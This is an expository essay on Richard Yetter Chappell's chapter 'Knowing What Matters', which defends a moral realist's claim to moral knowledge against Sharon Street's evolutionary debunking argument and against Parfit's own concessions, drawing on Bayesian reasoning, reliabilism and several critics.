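# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Knowing What Matters": how a moral realist can claim moral knowledge

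## Why is moral knowledge a problem for a realist such as Parfit?

"Knowing What Matters" is Richard Yetter Chappell's chapter in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of essays on Derek Parfit that Peter Singer edited. It belongs to moral epistemology, the study of how people can know, or reasonably believe, anything about right and wrong. Parfit (1942–2017) was among the most influential moral philosophers of his time, and he believed that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Chappell agrees, but he differs from Parfit over how to answer a sceptic who says that nobody could know moral truths of that kind.

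### Realism and the badness of pain

Hardly anyone denies that pain is bad, but philosophers disagree about what sort of claim this is. Parfit thought it amounts to more than the fact that people dislike pain. One of his reasons was the example of an imaginary man with what he called Future-Tuesday Indifference, which Chappell uses to introduce the subject in *Parfit's Ethics*, a short guide to Parfit's work. The man minds pain as much as anyone, except that he does not care about pain on a future Tuesday. Given a choice between an agonising operation next Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday. He has the facts right, since he knows how much it will hurt and that he will regret it. If reasons came only from desires, he would have no reason to choose differently, but Parfit thought he plainly has one. Making him consistent would not be enough to fix the problem, since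 he could become consistent by ceasing to care about agony on any day, which would make him worse.

On Parfit's view, everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even people who don't want to avoid it. This makes the badness of pain objective. Parfit also thought it was non-natural, meaning that it is not the kind of fact science studies. A neurologist could describe everything that happens in a patient's nerves, and how badly the patient wants the pain to stop, and still leave out the fact that there is a reason to stop it. Philosophers call this combination of views non-naturalist moral realism, or realism for short.

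Many people accept that pain is bad but reject this account of its badness. Naturalists think that badness is itself a natural property, in roughly the way that heat turned out to be the motion of molecules. Non-cognitivists think that someone who calls pain bad is expressing an attitude rather than describing anything. In *On What Matters*, the book that Chappell's chapter answers, Parfit (2011) wrote that both positions are "close to Nihilism", the view that nothing matters. Roughly, he thought that for something to matter is for people to have reasons to care about it, whether or not they do. If there were only natural facts, people's brains and habits would explain why they care about pain, but nothing would make their caring correct. Skorupski (2018), in a review of *On What Matters, Volume Three*, summarizes Parfit's position as the claim that either there are irreducible normative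 reasons, which nobody could restate in scientific terms, or nihilism is correct.

Parfit took this personally. Schroeder (2016), in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, quotes his remark that if the truths about what matters turned out to be reducible, he and two earlier moral philosophers, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, "would have wasted much of our lives". Schroeder, a cautious naturalist, thinks Parfit was wrong. He argues that a theory of what mattering consists in need not imply that nothing matters, and that a naturalist whose theory did imply it ought to drop the theory. That seems a fair reply. If so, a person could lose the argument about moral knowledge, give up realism, and still think that torture matters a great deal. Parfit disagreed, because he thought that if people could not have moral knowledge on realist terms, there were no moral truths to know.

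In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), Parfit called his view "Non-Realist Cognitivism" because he thought that moral truths, like those of arithmetic, do not depend on anything existing in some special part of reality. But he still took them to be objective and irreducible, which is all that "realism" means in this debate.

### The argument for moral ignorance

Non-natural truths don't cause anything. Pain makes people cry out, but the further fact that pain is bad has no effect. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell points out that moral facts that cause nothing fit easily into a world where physical effects have only physical causes, but that it is much harder to see how anyone finds out about them. A woman who sees a table believes it is there because light bounced off it into her eyes, whereas the badness of pain can't cause anyone to believe that pain is bad.

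Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, the draft of the chapter dated January 2012, builds the sceptic's argument from here. It has four steps.

1. Many incompatible moral outlooks are free of internal contradiction. Aliens might sincerely think that suffering is good in itself, find this obvious, and regard humans as bizarre for denying it. Other agents might think that pain matters except on future Tuesdays. Chappell calls this the fact of coherent moral diversity.
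2. Moral facts play no part in causing anyone's moral beliefs. Evolution, psychology and culture, or some other set of natural causes, explain why people believe what they do, and the explanation never mentions a moral fact. This is the causal irrelevance of the moral facts.
3. If realism is true, only one of the many coherent outlooks is correct. Since the moral facts had no influence on the natural causes of human belief, it would be a "striking coincidence" if those causes had led humans to the correct outlook, or anywhere near it.
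4. Nobody should believe in so improbable a coincidence. A realist must therefore admit to being ignorant of the moral truth.

Some readers will doubt that anyone could coherently value pain for its own sake. Chappell lets them substitute a milder moral error, since the argument needs only many consistent outlooks.

The first two steps create a problem only in combination. If there were a single consistent morality, careful reasoning would lead anybody to it from any starting point, and the causes of people's first moral beliefs would hardly matter. If moral facts influenced belief, the variety of consistent outlooks would be no more alarming than the variety of maps that someone could draw of an island while standing on it, since she could look to see which map was right. The realist's difficulty is that there are a great many consistent moralities and, apparently, no comparable way to check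 which is true. Chappell resists only the third step, because "coincidence" is a claim about odds, and the argument for those odds rests on a comparison between the realist and someone who is sure of having won a lottery.

The phrase "striking coincidence" comes from Sharon Street, the philosopher who has pressed this line of argument hardest. Parfit called such reasoning "the Naturalist Argument for Normative Skepticism", which is slightly unfair to Street, who is not a sceptic about morality. She concludes only that if realism is true, people are ignorant of what is right and wrong. Most people are quite sure they know that torture for fun is wrong, so Street recommends giving up realism. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, had already argued that realists cannot satisfactorily explain how evolutionary influences on human values relate to the independent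 truths they believe in, and that their opponents have no such difficulty.

Street prefers constructivism, on which a normative claim is true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted in Schwartz and Velasco 2019). The practical point of view is the standpoint of somebody who already values things. Suppose a father values his daughter's health, and smoke in the house would harm it. It follows from his values and the facts that he has a reason to smoke outside. According to Street, this is enough to make the claim about his reason true.

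On this view the coincidence disappears. Evolution could have given the father almost any values, and the moral truths that apply to him would still derive from them. He can still be mistaken, because he may not know about the smoke or may fail to think the matter through. But there are no independent moral truths that his whole outlook could fail to match. The drawback is that an agent with sufficiently horrible values has horrible reasons. One of Street's own examples is an "ideally coherent Caligula", a tyrant whose values are perfectly consistent with one another. If his values favour gratuitous torture, and would still favour it however hard he thought, constructivism implies that he ought to torture. Realists think that he ought not to, however coherent his values are.

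### Parfit's clock and his two concessions

Parfit had an account of moral knowledge that needs no causal contact with moral facts. Following Sidgwick, he thought that people need senses, or something like them, only to detect facts that could have been otherwise, such as whether it is raining. The truths of logic, arithmetic and fundamental ethics could not have been otherwise. Some of them are self-evident, in the sense that fully understanding them gives a person enough justification to believe them. Parfit thought we can know that pain is bad without an experiment, just as we can know that two and two make four.

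The pain-loving alien will also report that his view is self-evident, so the sceptic can ask why we should think the human sense of what is obvious is any better than the alien's.

Parfit rejected the terms of the question. In a passage from volume 2 of *On What Matters* that Chappell quotes, Parfit imagines a "whimsical despot" who orders people to show that a clock is telling the correct time without making any assumptions about the correct time. Nobody could do this, because people check a clock against another clock or the sun, and every such check assumes something about the time. But their failure would not be evidence that the clock was wrong. Similarly, Parfit argued, nobody could show that natural selection had led humans to some true moral beliefs without assuming that particular moral beliefs are true. He thought this inability did not count against the beliefs.

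The clock example does not establish that anybody's moral beliefs are correct, and the alien could use the same defence. Parfit uses it only to shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, who now has to find something wrong with human moral beliefs beyond the fact that nobody can confirm them independently. Chappell agrees with Parfit up to this point, but he calls the next step "an odd turn" because Parfit grants the sceptic two things.

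One problem for Parfit concerned evolution. He wrote that if evolutionary forces had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would "count strongly against" the idea that people believe such things in response to their intrinsic credibility. (A claim has intrinsic credibility if it merits belief on its own account, without support from other claims, as self-evident truths do.) He therefore had to deny that evolution was the main source of people's normative beliefs, and he spent several pages doing so.

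The other concession was about disagreement. People might know all the relevant facts, reason without mistakes, and still hold deeply conflicting moral beliefs. If there were strong reasons to expect this of real people, Parfit thought, it would be hard to defend the idea that anyone can recognise moral truths by intuition. Each side would have to believe that it alone had this ability. "How could we be so special?" he asked. The mere possibility of pain-loving aliens bothered him far less, because someone can have an ability even if she might have lacked it. He therefore set out to argue that real people would not disagree so deeply under ideal conditions. This fitted his argument in the first volume that three rival traditions in moral theory converge when each is at its best.

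Once a realist makes both concessions, their claim to know that pain is bad depends on how natural selection shaped human minds and on what other people would believe if they thought as well as anyone can. A philosopher cannot settle either question by thinking about pain.

### From blog post to book

Chappell's reply started as a blog post of May 2011 about a then unpublished article by Street, "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It". Street had aimed the article at another realist, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions explains in its series *Objectivity and Truth* (2010). Chappell's draft of January 2012 reuses long stretches of the post and adds the material on disagreement. The collection came out five years later. Most of its contributors were philosophers who wanted to answer Parfit's criticism of them, but Chappell was a realist who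 thought that Parfit's defence of realism was too timid.

The third volume of *On What Matters*, which contains Parfit's replies to the collection, also appeared in 2017, shortly after his death. In his reply to Chappell (pp. 286–290), Parfit stands by both concessions. Chappell discussed the exchange in a 2018 blog post, *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters*, and was disappointed that Parfit had restated his view on disagreement without arguing for it.

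Reviewers of the collection, *Does Anything Really Matter?*, mostly discussed other things, and two of them gave the chapter a sentence or less. Sepielli gave it a paragraph and called it well worth reading, but questioned its reply to Street. Street wants realists to explain why moral beliefs are reliable without relying on those same beliefs, and Chappell advises realists to reject the demand. Sepielli's response is "Maybe," but he argues that the demand can be met, since Street's own theory meets it and so does the ordinary account of how people perceive tables and chairs. If nobody could give such an account of perception, he argues, people would find that mysterious and trust their eyes less, and he asks why ethics should be held to a lower standard.

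The question also has some force against Parfit's clock. Nobody can check a clock without assuming something about the time, but a clockmaker who doesn't know the time can still explain why a clock of that design keeps time. Realists have no comparable explanation of why moral beliefs would be reliable. Chappell thinks they don't need one. He argues that people whose minds respond in the right way to moral reasons can have moral knowledge, whatever natural process gave them those minds and even if they can't prove to a doubter that their minds are reliable.

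## Does it matter where our moral beliefs came from?

Chappell thinks Parfit did not need to deny that evolution was the main source of people's moral beliefs. If natural selection did not give people the belief that pain is bad, some other natural process did, such as upbringing or the spread of cultures, and moral facts played no part in that process either. A realist who distrusts evolution because it has no connection with moral truth should distrust these other processes just as much.

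### Evolution and the other natural causes

Parfit agreed that intrinsic credibility causes nothing, although his wording suggests that it and evolution are rival explanations of why people believe what they do. On his view, a person responds to intrinsic credibility by having a mind disposed to believe the right things, and evolution may have given her such a mind. He even allowed, in one case, that where accepting certain moral beliefs had helped a whole community to survive and flourish, this "does not as such cast doubt" on them.

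Chappell suggests one reason Parfit might have been more critical of selection between individuals, which is that one might expect it to produce selfish moral beliefs. But the problem would then be the beliefs' selfishness, not their source. People's actual moral beliefs are also not especially selfish, even if evolution produced them, since most people think they should help others.

This leaves Parfit with a dilemma, because he needs a reason to trust evolution less than other natural causes. If he sets aside all his moral beliefs while he looks for one, he cannot say that evolution tends to lead people astray, because he has no idea what would count as astray. If he keeps his moral beliefs, he can check evolution's results against them, and he will find that it produced roughly the beliefs he thinks are true.

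Chappell imagines how humans would judge an alien species. Before learning anything about the aliens, humans would have no grounds to expect them to have sound morals. If the aliens turned out to be kind to one another and to other creatures, humans would conclude that they had got morality roughly right, whatever process had made them that way. Humans might also notice that kindness tends to evolve in social animals that benefit from cooperation and whose young need their parents for a long time. Humans evolved in those conditions too. Chappell admits that it "sounds hopelessly circular" for humans to vouch for their own morals in this way, and he doesn't expect to impress a sceptic. He wants to show only that a realist who starts from her own beliefs has no reason to abandon them when she learns where they came from.

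This argument succeeds against Parfit. It also frees realists from an ongoing factual dispute. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about whether natural selection produced human morality at all, and on Parfit's view a realist has to hope that such doubts hold up.

A sceptic, however, can accept that all natural causes of moral belief are alike and conclude that they all undermine moral knowledge. McKay (2023) comes close to this in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, which defends the evolutionary argument against realism. McKay thinks the argument would still hold if culture turned out to have shaped our morals more than biology had, since cultural evolution is also unlikely to track moral truth. So the dilemma shows that Parfit was wrong to single out evolution, but a realist still has to explain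 why natural causes in general don't undermine moral knowledge.

### The truth test and the hypnotist

In the third volume of *On What Matters* (pp. 286–288), Parfit replied that we don't know enough about the other possible causes of our normative beliefs to assume that they were all unrelated to the truth. He thought evolution was a special case because the same beliefs would have evolved "whether or not they were true".

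Chappell answered in March 2018 that no natural cause of a moral belief could pass this test. A woman who sees rain believes that it is raining, and she would have believed that it was dry if it had been. But if, impossibly, pain weren't bad, she would still believe that it was. Badness has no effects, so her nerves, parents and ancestors would all be the same. This holds even if she reached the belief by careful reflection, because her brain would have gone through the same reflections. Arithmetic, Parfit's own model for ethics, also fails the test if numbers cause nothing.

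The test requires what philosophers call sensitivity. Chappell thinks older sceptical puzzles had already shown this requirement to be too strict. A person's belief that they are not a brain in a vat is not sensitive, because they would still believe it if they were one.

Chappell clearly has the better argument here. Parfit could have kept the sensitivity test only by giving moral facts causal power, which he refused to do, or by giving up moral knowledge. But not all debunkers rely on sensitivity. McKay describes another version of the debunking argument, on which our moral beliefs could easily have been wrong. If humans had evolved to be more like bees, they might have felt a duty to kill unproductive males. This version requires us to imagine only a different human history, not a different moral truth. Chappell answers that being lucky to have a good mind is different from making a lucky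 guess.

Parfit's second reply was an example. Suppose we discover that we believe incest between siblings is wrong because a hypnotist tossed a coin and then gave us that belief. If the coin had landed the other way, the hypnotist would have made us believe that such incest is not wrong. Parfit thought that after this discovery we could not justifiably assume that our belief was true.

Chappell agrees, but says that we were never entitled simply to assume it. We should examine the belief in light of everything else we believe. We may find no good reason to condemn incest between siblings, or we may find one in its likely consequences. Either way, whether a good justification exists doesn't depend on the hypnotist. Chappell accuses Parfit of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

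This seems too quick. McKay compares debunking to the discovery that one is red-green colour-blind. A man who learns this about himself can no longer rely on the fact that a wall looks green to him, though it may still be green. Similarly, if the hypnotised man's only reason for thinking incest wrong was that it struck him as wrong, he has lost that reason. Chappell thinks that people are entitled to a "default trust" in their moral beliefs, and a coin toss is surely the kind of thing that could remove it. So Parfit has the stronger position on this example. The damage is small, though, because the man still has all the moral beliefs that the hypnotist left alone, and he can use them to decide what to think about incest.

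A reader commenting as Brandon on Chappell's blog pointed out that this remedy might not always be available. If every moral belief we have came from a coin toss, or from some other process equally unconnected to truth, we could defend any one of them only by relying on others that are just as doubtful. McKay makes a similar point about a scientist whose incompetent assistants have supplied bad data. The scientist might correct the data with knowledge acquired elsewhere, but without such knowledge, no amount of careful thought will fix it.

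Chappell argued that people can check a few of their moral beliefs against the rest, but that the whole set is never in dispute at once. He also argued that the whole set should be judged by how good it is, regardless of how people came to hold it.

Chappell's first answer is in the spirit of Parfit's clock, since he refuses to defend all our moral beliefs without relying on any of them. But the reader did more than demand proof. Someone with no other way of telling the time needn't distrust a clock just because she can't check it, but she has an excellent reason to distrust it if she learns that somebody set it by spinning the hands with his eyes shut. That is partly because she had no idea what time it was before she looked. Chappell has to say that ethics is different, and that we have some reason to think pain is bad apart from the fact that we believe it.

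### Favouring one's own children

A drawback of Chappell's position is that it rules out an argument some philosophers would like to use. Utilitarians think that everyone's happiness counts equally, while most people think that they may, and indeed should, put their own children first. Utilitarians could reply that parents who favoured their children left more descendants, so evolution would have given us this conviction whether or not it was correct, and we should discount it.

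In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) applied this reasoning to a problem Sidgwick couldn't solve. He found it equally evident that a person should pursue her own good and that she should pursue everyone's good impartially, and he couldn't say which should take priority when the two conflict. They argued that impartiality should, because evolution explains our partiality towards ourselves and our families but not the principle of impartial benevolence, which we grasp through a general ability to reason. They make the same case on Parfit's behalf in their essay in *Does Anything Really Matter?*

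If Chappell is right, the argument fails as it stands. If an evolutionary origin doesn't count against the belief that pain is bad, it can't count against the belief that parents owe more to their own children. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Chappell's views. He pointed out that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad as easily as almost any other, since animals that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. If evolution discredits partiality, it discredits this belief too. Impartial benevolence would then require us to give everyone's good equal weight, but we would have no idea whether avoiding pain was part of anyone's good. If we can instead defend the belief that pain is bad by appealing to how firmly we hold it, people who are equally sure that they should favour their children can defend partiality in the same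 way. Kahane advised utilitarians to stop using such arguments.

Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, thinks that even pure egoism can resist the evolutionary argument. Natural selection favours a mixture of self-concern and care for relatives, which is neither egoism nor impartiality. Some bias towards oneself is useful for survival, but so is a talent for arithmetic, and nobody doubts that seven and five make twelve because of that. Crisp has nonetheless moved towards utilitarianism, partly because egoism depends on a self that persists through time, and he now has doubts about whether there is one.

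Chappell accepts that evolution left people with biases, and thinks we can find them by reasoning from our core moral commitments. A utilitarian, for example, can still argue that favouring one's own child is arbitrary. If the argument is good, evolution may help explain why people still resist it. The moral argument has to come first, but that limitation seems acceptable.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, found this attitude very puzzling. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a graduate student had told him that many philosophers regard the evolutionary details as a red herring, and Chappell added that he had argued the same. Miller thought the details mattered hugely. He argued that we could trust our impartial intuitions if selection had favoured accurate mental models of all sentient beings as worthy of moral concern, but should distrust our partial intuitions if it had favoured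 giving too much weight to our own children. He added that we trust our perception of nearby objects more than our hunches about national economies, for good evolutionary reasons.

Both of Miller's moral examples rest on a moral assumption. A model of sentient beings as worthy of concern is accurate only if they are worthy of concern, and a parent gives a child too much weight only if morality requires less. Someone who makes these assumptions can use evolution to work out which intuitions to trust, and Chappell would not object. The example of nearby objects is harder for Chappell, because we can explain why evolution made us reliable there without first deciding which objects are nearby.

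### Street's demand for an explanation

Street thinks this difference between eyesight and ethics is fatal to realism. Chappell describes the difference in terms of two kinds of explanation. A constitutive explanation appeals only to the general nature of a subject to show that people can be reliable about it. For example, we can explain how creatures could evolve to detect physical objects by pointing out that such objects have effects, without mentioning any particular table or tree. Street's constructivism allows a similar explanation in ethics, since a person who reasons carefully should find out what follows from her own values.

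A substantive explanation assumes particular claims within the subject. The realist says that helping others is good, that evolution among social animals led humans to believe this, and that evolution therefore led them to a true belief. In *Striking coincidences*, Hopster (2019) discusses a well-known version by David Enoch, another realist. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, so those beliefs will tend to favour things that really are good.

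Street finds such explanations worthless. She concedes that any defence of our reliability will eventually beg the question, since even our explanation of why eyesight is reliable rests on science, and science rests on observation. But she distinguishes explanations that are "ultimately" question-begging from those that are "trivially" so, and she puts the realist's in the second group because, in her view, it merely repeats that our moral beliefs are true. She wants some account of how moral knowledge works, though it need not resemble our account of perception.

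Chappell argues that realists should reject what he calls "Street's principle", the rule that only constitutive explanations count. He relies on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Someone using this method may draw on all her beliefs, including the belief that helping others is good. That belief gives her a reason to think that evolution led us toward true moral beliefs. The reason isn't independent of her moral beliefs, but Chappell sees no ground for denying that it is a reason. He also thinks it is sensible to be more confident that gratuitous torture is wrong than that Street's principle is true.

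Chappell's best argument concerns induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone could reason the other way round, taking every past sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. We think this person is badly wrong, but we can't show it without using induction. Pointing out how well induction has worked would only strengthen his conviction that it is about to fail. Hardly anyone gives up induction for this reason. If Street's principle applied to every subject, we would have to give up induction, along with the scientific account of eyesight, which biologists use induction to establish.

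This makes the principle hard to accept as a general rule. Street could still say that ethics is worse off than perception, and Chappell grants that the circle is tighter in ethics. That difference might reasonably make a realist less confident, but Street uses the lottery argument to try to show that the realist should have almost no confidence at all.

### The normative lottery

Street thinks the moral realist is as unreasonable as someone who enters the New York Lottery and insists that she has won, with no evidence except that she entered. The tickets stand for all the consistent moral outlooks, including ones that value counting blades of grass or clasping one's hands above everything else. She argues that since nothing steered us towards the winning ticket, we have almost certainly lost.

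Realists can object to this comparison with a lottery in several ways. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, points out that it works only if the holders of the other outlooks really disagree with us. If creatures with a very different history mean something else by "wrong", their beliefs and ours may both be true. Other realists deny that there are so many rival outlooks. Hopster reports William FitzPatrick's view that an outlook built around hand-clasping is not an intelligible system of values. But Hopster thinks that a realist who says this must explain why the intelligible outlooks happen to be the ones humans were likely to reach.

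Chappell grants Street that there are many possible moral views, like tickets in a lottery, but disputes that each is equally likely to be true. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, and it would be crazy to think ticket 139583923 more likely to win than the others. No chance process selected the moral truth, so we needn't treat "pain is good" as being as likely as "pain is bad". Chappell finds the second overwhelmingly more likely.

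Street might answer that the moral truth may have been fixed all along, but we got our outlook by chance, because evolution could have given us any of a great many. But we can now see which outlook we got. Suppose a woman is handed a lottery ticket at random and sees that its number ends in seven. If she has good reason to think the winning number also ends in seven, it doesn't matter that she got her ticket by chance. The question is whether she has such a reason.

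Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a realist considers her moral outlook on its merits, ignoring the fact that she holds it, and thinks it 80 per cent likely to be roughly correct. This is her prior, her confidence before she takes the evidence into account. Suppose also that, given human evolution and her upbringing, there was a 30 per cent chance that she would end up with this outlook. If moral facts cause nothing, and nothing else links these natural causes to the moral truth, the chance was 30 per cent whether the outlook is correct or not. By the standard rule for updating on evidence, known as Bayes' theorem, her confidence after reflecting on all this should be

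(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.8.

She ends up where she started, as does a sceptic who thinks there are a thousand possible outlooks, all equally likely. The table also includes the case of a woman who sees a table and had no idea beforehand whether one was there.

| | Prior | Chance of the belief if true | Chance of the belief if false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, about her moral outlook | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
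| Sceptic, about the same outlook | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Woman who sees a table | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Seeing a table is excellent evidence that it is there, because we probably wouldn't have seen one otherwise, but holding a moral belief is no evidence that the belief is true. The hypnotist case therefore matters to anyone who had treated the strength of his feelings about incest as a sign that it was wrong. The result is also uncomfortable for realists, since it means that the near-universal conviction that pain is bad does nothing to support the claim that it is. But it doesn't help Street either, because learning the origins of her moral outlook lowers a realist's confidence only if those origins made false beliefs likelier than true ones. Chappell allows for one such case, an all-knowing demon who sets out to give people false moral beliefs.

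The disagreement is therefore about the priors. A debunker will say that the realist has no right to her 80 per cent, because she arrived at it with a brain that evolution built. She did, but the sceptic arrived at equal odds with the same kind of brain. Equal odds also depend on how one counts outlooks. If an outlook devoted to counting to 78 and another devoted to counting to 79 are counted separately, eccentric outlooks will far outnumber the rest, and it is hard to say why anyone should count that way.

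Street could insist that rationality requires equal odds, whatever anyone is inclined to think. Chappell replies that she would then be relying on the sort of objective truth she rejects, one about what people ought to believe. This reply isn't decisive, because a critic may borrow a view to show that it defeats itself. But a realist who believes in objective truths about what is reasonable doesn't have to accept Street's account of them. The realist can say that it is reasonable to begin by thinking that pain is probably bad, and unreasonable to begin by thinking it equally likely to be good, even though the aliens who love pain would say the reverse.

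## What makes a moral belief knowledge, on Chappell's account?

A realist who says it is reasonable to start out thinking that pain is bad needs to explain why. On Chappell's account, moral knowledge depends on having the right kind of mind. He calls this account a rough sketch and doesn't think it is the only option open to realists.

### The fittingness view

Chappell thinks there is a fact about which minds are "fitting", or substantively rational. A fitting mind responds correctly to reasons. If smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, a fitting mind that seems to see smoke will be inclined to believe there is one. If an outcome is worth wanting for its own sake, a fitting mind will want it. Such a mind accepts valid inferences and expects the future to resemble the past. It also starts from the belief that pain is bad, though further thought could overturn that belief. A fitting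 mind's conclusions are justified, and those that are also true can be knowledge.

On this account, people can have moral knowledge even if moral facts don't cause anything. Evolution and upbringing could produce a fitting mind by natural means, and a human who thinks pain is bad can then know that it is. The alien who thinks pain is good lacks moral knowledge because he is responding to a reason that doesn't exist.

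This is close to reliabilism, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable method. Someone who can tell a chick's sex at a glance, and is nearly always right, knows that the chick is male even if she can't say how she knows. Her knowledge doesn't depend on whether she could have learned a worse method. Reliabilists therefore don't need to worry about Street's coincidence. They can also explain what is wrong with the comparison to a lottery, since no method reliably predicts a fair lottery but some people may be reliable judges of right and wrong.

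Chappell doesn't accept reliabilism as it stands, because of the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. Suppose a computer feeds a brain in a vat exactly the experiences that an ordinary woman is having. Nearly all the brain's beliefs about its surroundings are false, so its methods are unreliable, and a simple reliabilist has to call its beliefs unjustified. Chappell thinks the brain is just as reasonable as the woman. He concludes that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is going on in the believer's mind.

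To keep the link with reliability, he suggests averaging over all the ways the world could have been. He calls the result "a priori expected reliabilism" ("a priori" means before any evidence comes in). In symbols, a method's expected reliability is

Σ (probability of a possible world × share of true beliefs the method yields there).

Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary worlds have a total probability of 95 per cent and brain-in-a-vat worlds 5 per cent. Suppose also that trusting one's senses yields 90 per cent true beliefs in ordinary worlds and none in the others. The method's expected reliability is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855. This figure is the same for the woman and the brain, because the probabilities don't depend on which world is real.

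These probabilities must be objective. Chappell thinks some possible worlds were, as a brute fact, more likely to exist than others. Perhaps simple and uniform worlds were more likely, which would explain why induction is reasonable. He admits that this view is controversial. It also commits realists to further facts that cause nothing and that nobody can check.

The averaging matters a good deal for eyesight but hardly at all for basic moral beliefs. Realists like Parfit think that if pain is bad, it is bad in every possible world. A mind disposed to believe that pain is bad would then score 100 per cent whatever the probabilities, and the alien would score zero. So the expected reliability of a basic moral belief depends only on whether it is true.

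An example from Lutz's *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* shows that that can't be all there is to knowledge. A stage magician hypnotises Connie so that whenever a bell rings, she believes that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. He picked the claim at random and thinks it is false. Methane couldn't have been made of anything else, so Connie's new disposition can only give her a true belief. But she is right by accident, and plainly doesn't know any chemistry.

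### Understanding and luck

Chappell agrees that reliability is not enough for knowledge. He imagines someone who automatically repeats that slavery is wrong, with no idea why. A fitting person has a web of moral beliefs and understands how some of them explain others. She could see that an employer who locks up his workers' passports is acting like a slaveholder even though he pays them, and that a parent who makes a child wash the dishes is not, even though the child is unpaid and can't resign.

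Connie fails this requirement because she understands nothing about methane. But it helps less with the belief that pain is bad, since there may be no deeper reason why pain is bad. A fitting person can work out what the badness of pain implies for strangers and animals, but the alien can work out just as carefully what would follow if pain were good. For beliefs this basic, Chappell has to say that some merit belief in themselves and others don't.

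Chappell also needs to distinguish making a lucky guess from being lucky to have a good mind, since evolution might have given us very different minds. A student who guesses correctly in an exam doesn't know the answer, but one who learned it because she was lucky to have good teachers does. If we learn that we could easily have ended up with a less rational mind, Chappell thinks the appropriate response is "Thank goodness I didn't!"

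He later gave a more extreme example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The lightning could just as easily have created a fool. But Chappell thinks that if the duplicate works through a proof, the duplicate is as justified in believing the result as anyone could be.

This seems right about mathematics. However, Swamp-Euler can check each step of his proof, and nobody can check in this way that pain is bad. His trust in the most basic principles of arithmetic is a closer comparison, and that trust does still seem well founded. Connie's case also shows that luck in acquiring a disposition is not always harmless, since she was lucky to acquire one that never misleads her and she still lacks knowledge. The quality of Swamp-Euler's mind must make the difference, so Chappell needs the fittingness view as well as the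 distinction between kinds of luck.

### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch, whose evolutionary defence of realism came up earlier, has a different aim. As Lutz explains, Enoch thinks the realist's main problem is to explain why people's moral judgments tend to match the moral truths if neither produces the other.

He appeals to the goodness of survival to supply a third factor that explains both our moral beliefs and their truth. Feeding children keeps them alive, which explains why evolution favoured people who thought it was good to feed them. If survival is good, the same fact also makes it good to feed them.

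Chappell cites Enoch, and his own remarks about kindness evolving in social animals are a third-factor explanation. But the fittingness view doesn't need one. Suppose the lightning had created a wise moral judge instead of a mathematician. No third factor would link her beliefs to the moral truth, so Enoch could not explain why she was right. Chappell would still say that she had moral knowledge. His view is therefore less vulnerable than Enoch's to new findings in biology, but it also explains less, because it gives no reason to expect anyone to have a fitting mind.

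### Korman and Locke's objection

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, think such realists lose the argument as soon as they grant that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor are explained by them. They use the term "minimalists" for people who grant this and then defend their own reliability by relying on their moral beliefs, and they include Parfit and Enoch. They don't discuss Chappell, but he grants the same thing.

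They are friendlier to minimalists than Street is. They don't object that the defence is circular, since a ban on circularity would lead to scepticism about everything, and they agree that people may begin by trusting their moral beliefs. But people can lose this entitlement. Their principle is roughly that people ought to suspend a belief about a subject if they think no facts about that subject explain the belief or are explained by it.

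They support the principle with examples. In one, some Martians convince Jack of their superior intellect and tell him that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that shows the tracks of particles. Jack then finds out that the Martians have never done any physics. They said "proton" because a deep law of Martian psychology makes them like the sound of the word. It would obviously be a bad defense of Jack's belief to reason that protons cause the streaks by a law of nature, that the Martians were bound to tell him so, and that he could therefore hardly have been wrong.

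A third factor wouldn't help Jack. Suppose he learns in a normal way that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, and he concludes without looking that there is a streak. The proton caused both the streak and his belief in it, but he still ought to suspend the belief because he relied on the Martians in forming it.

Chappell could agree about Jack for a different reason. Jack's only ground for connecting the streaks with protons was the Martians' word, which he now knows to be worthless, and the claim isn't credible in itself. Chappell would say that "pain is bad" is credible in itself, so it doesn't need support from testimony.

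He took this line with a reader of his blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015). The reader had met a man who had seen the end of the world in a vision, and worried that Chappell's view would let the man dismiss the suggestion that drugs had caused it. Chappell answered that the world was very unlikely to end the next day and that such a vision was poor evidence anyway. Whether the man had taken drugs was "neither here nor there". That goes a little far, since a sober witness is usually more reliable than a drugged one, but we can certainly reject the prophecy without knowing whether the man had taken drugs.

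In a harder case from Korman and Locke, Neora finds it intuitively obvious that an all-powerful god exists. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation, and that its designers could get minds to work only by giving them this belief. She accepts that the god, if there is one, had nothing to do with her belief. Korman and Locke think she should give it up, even though she could not easily have believed anything else.

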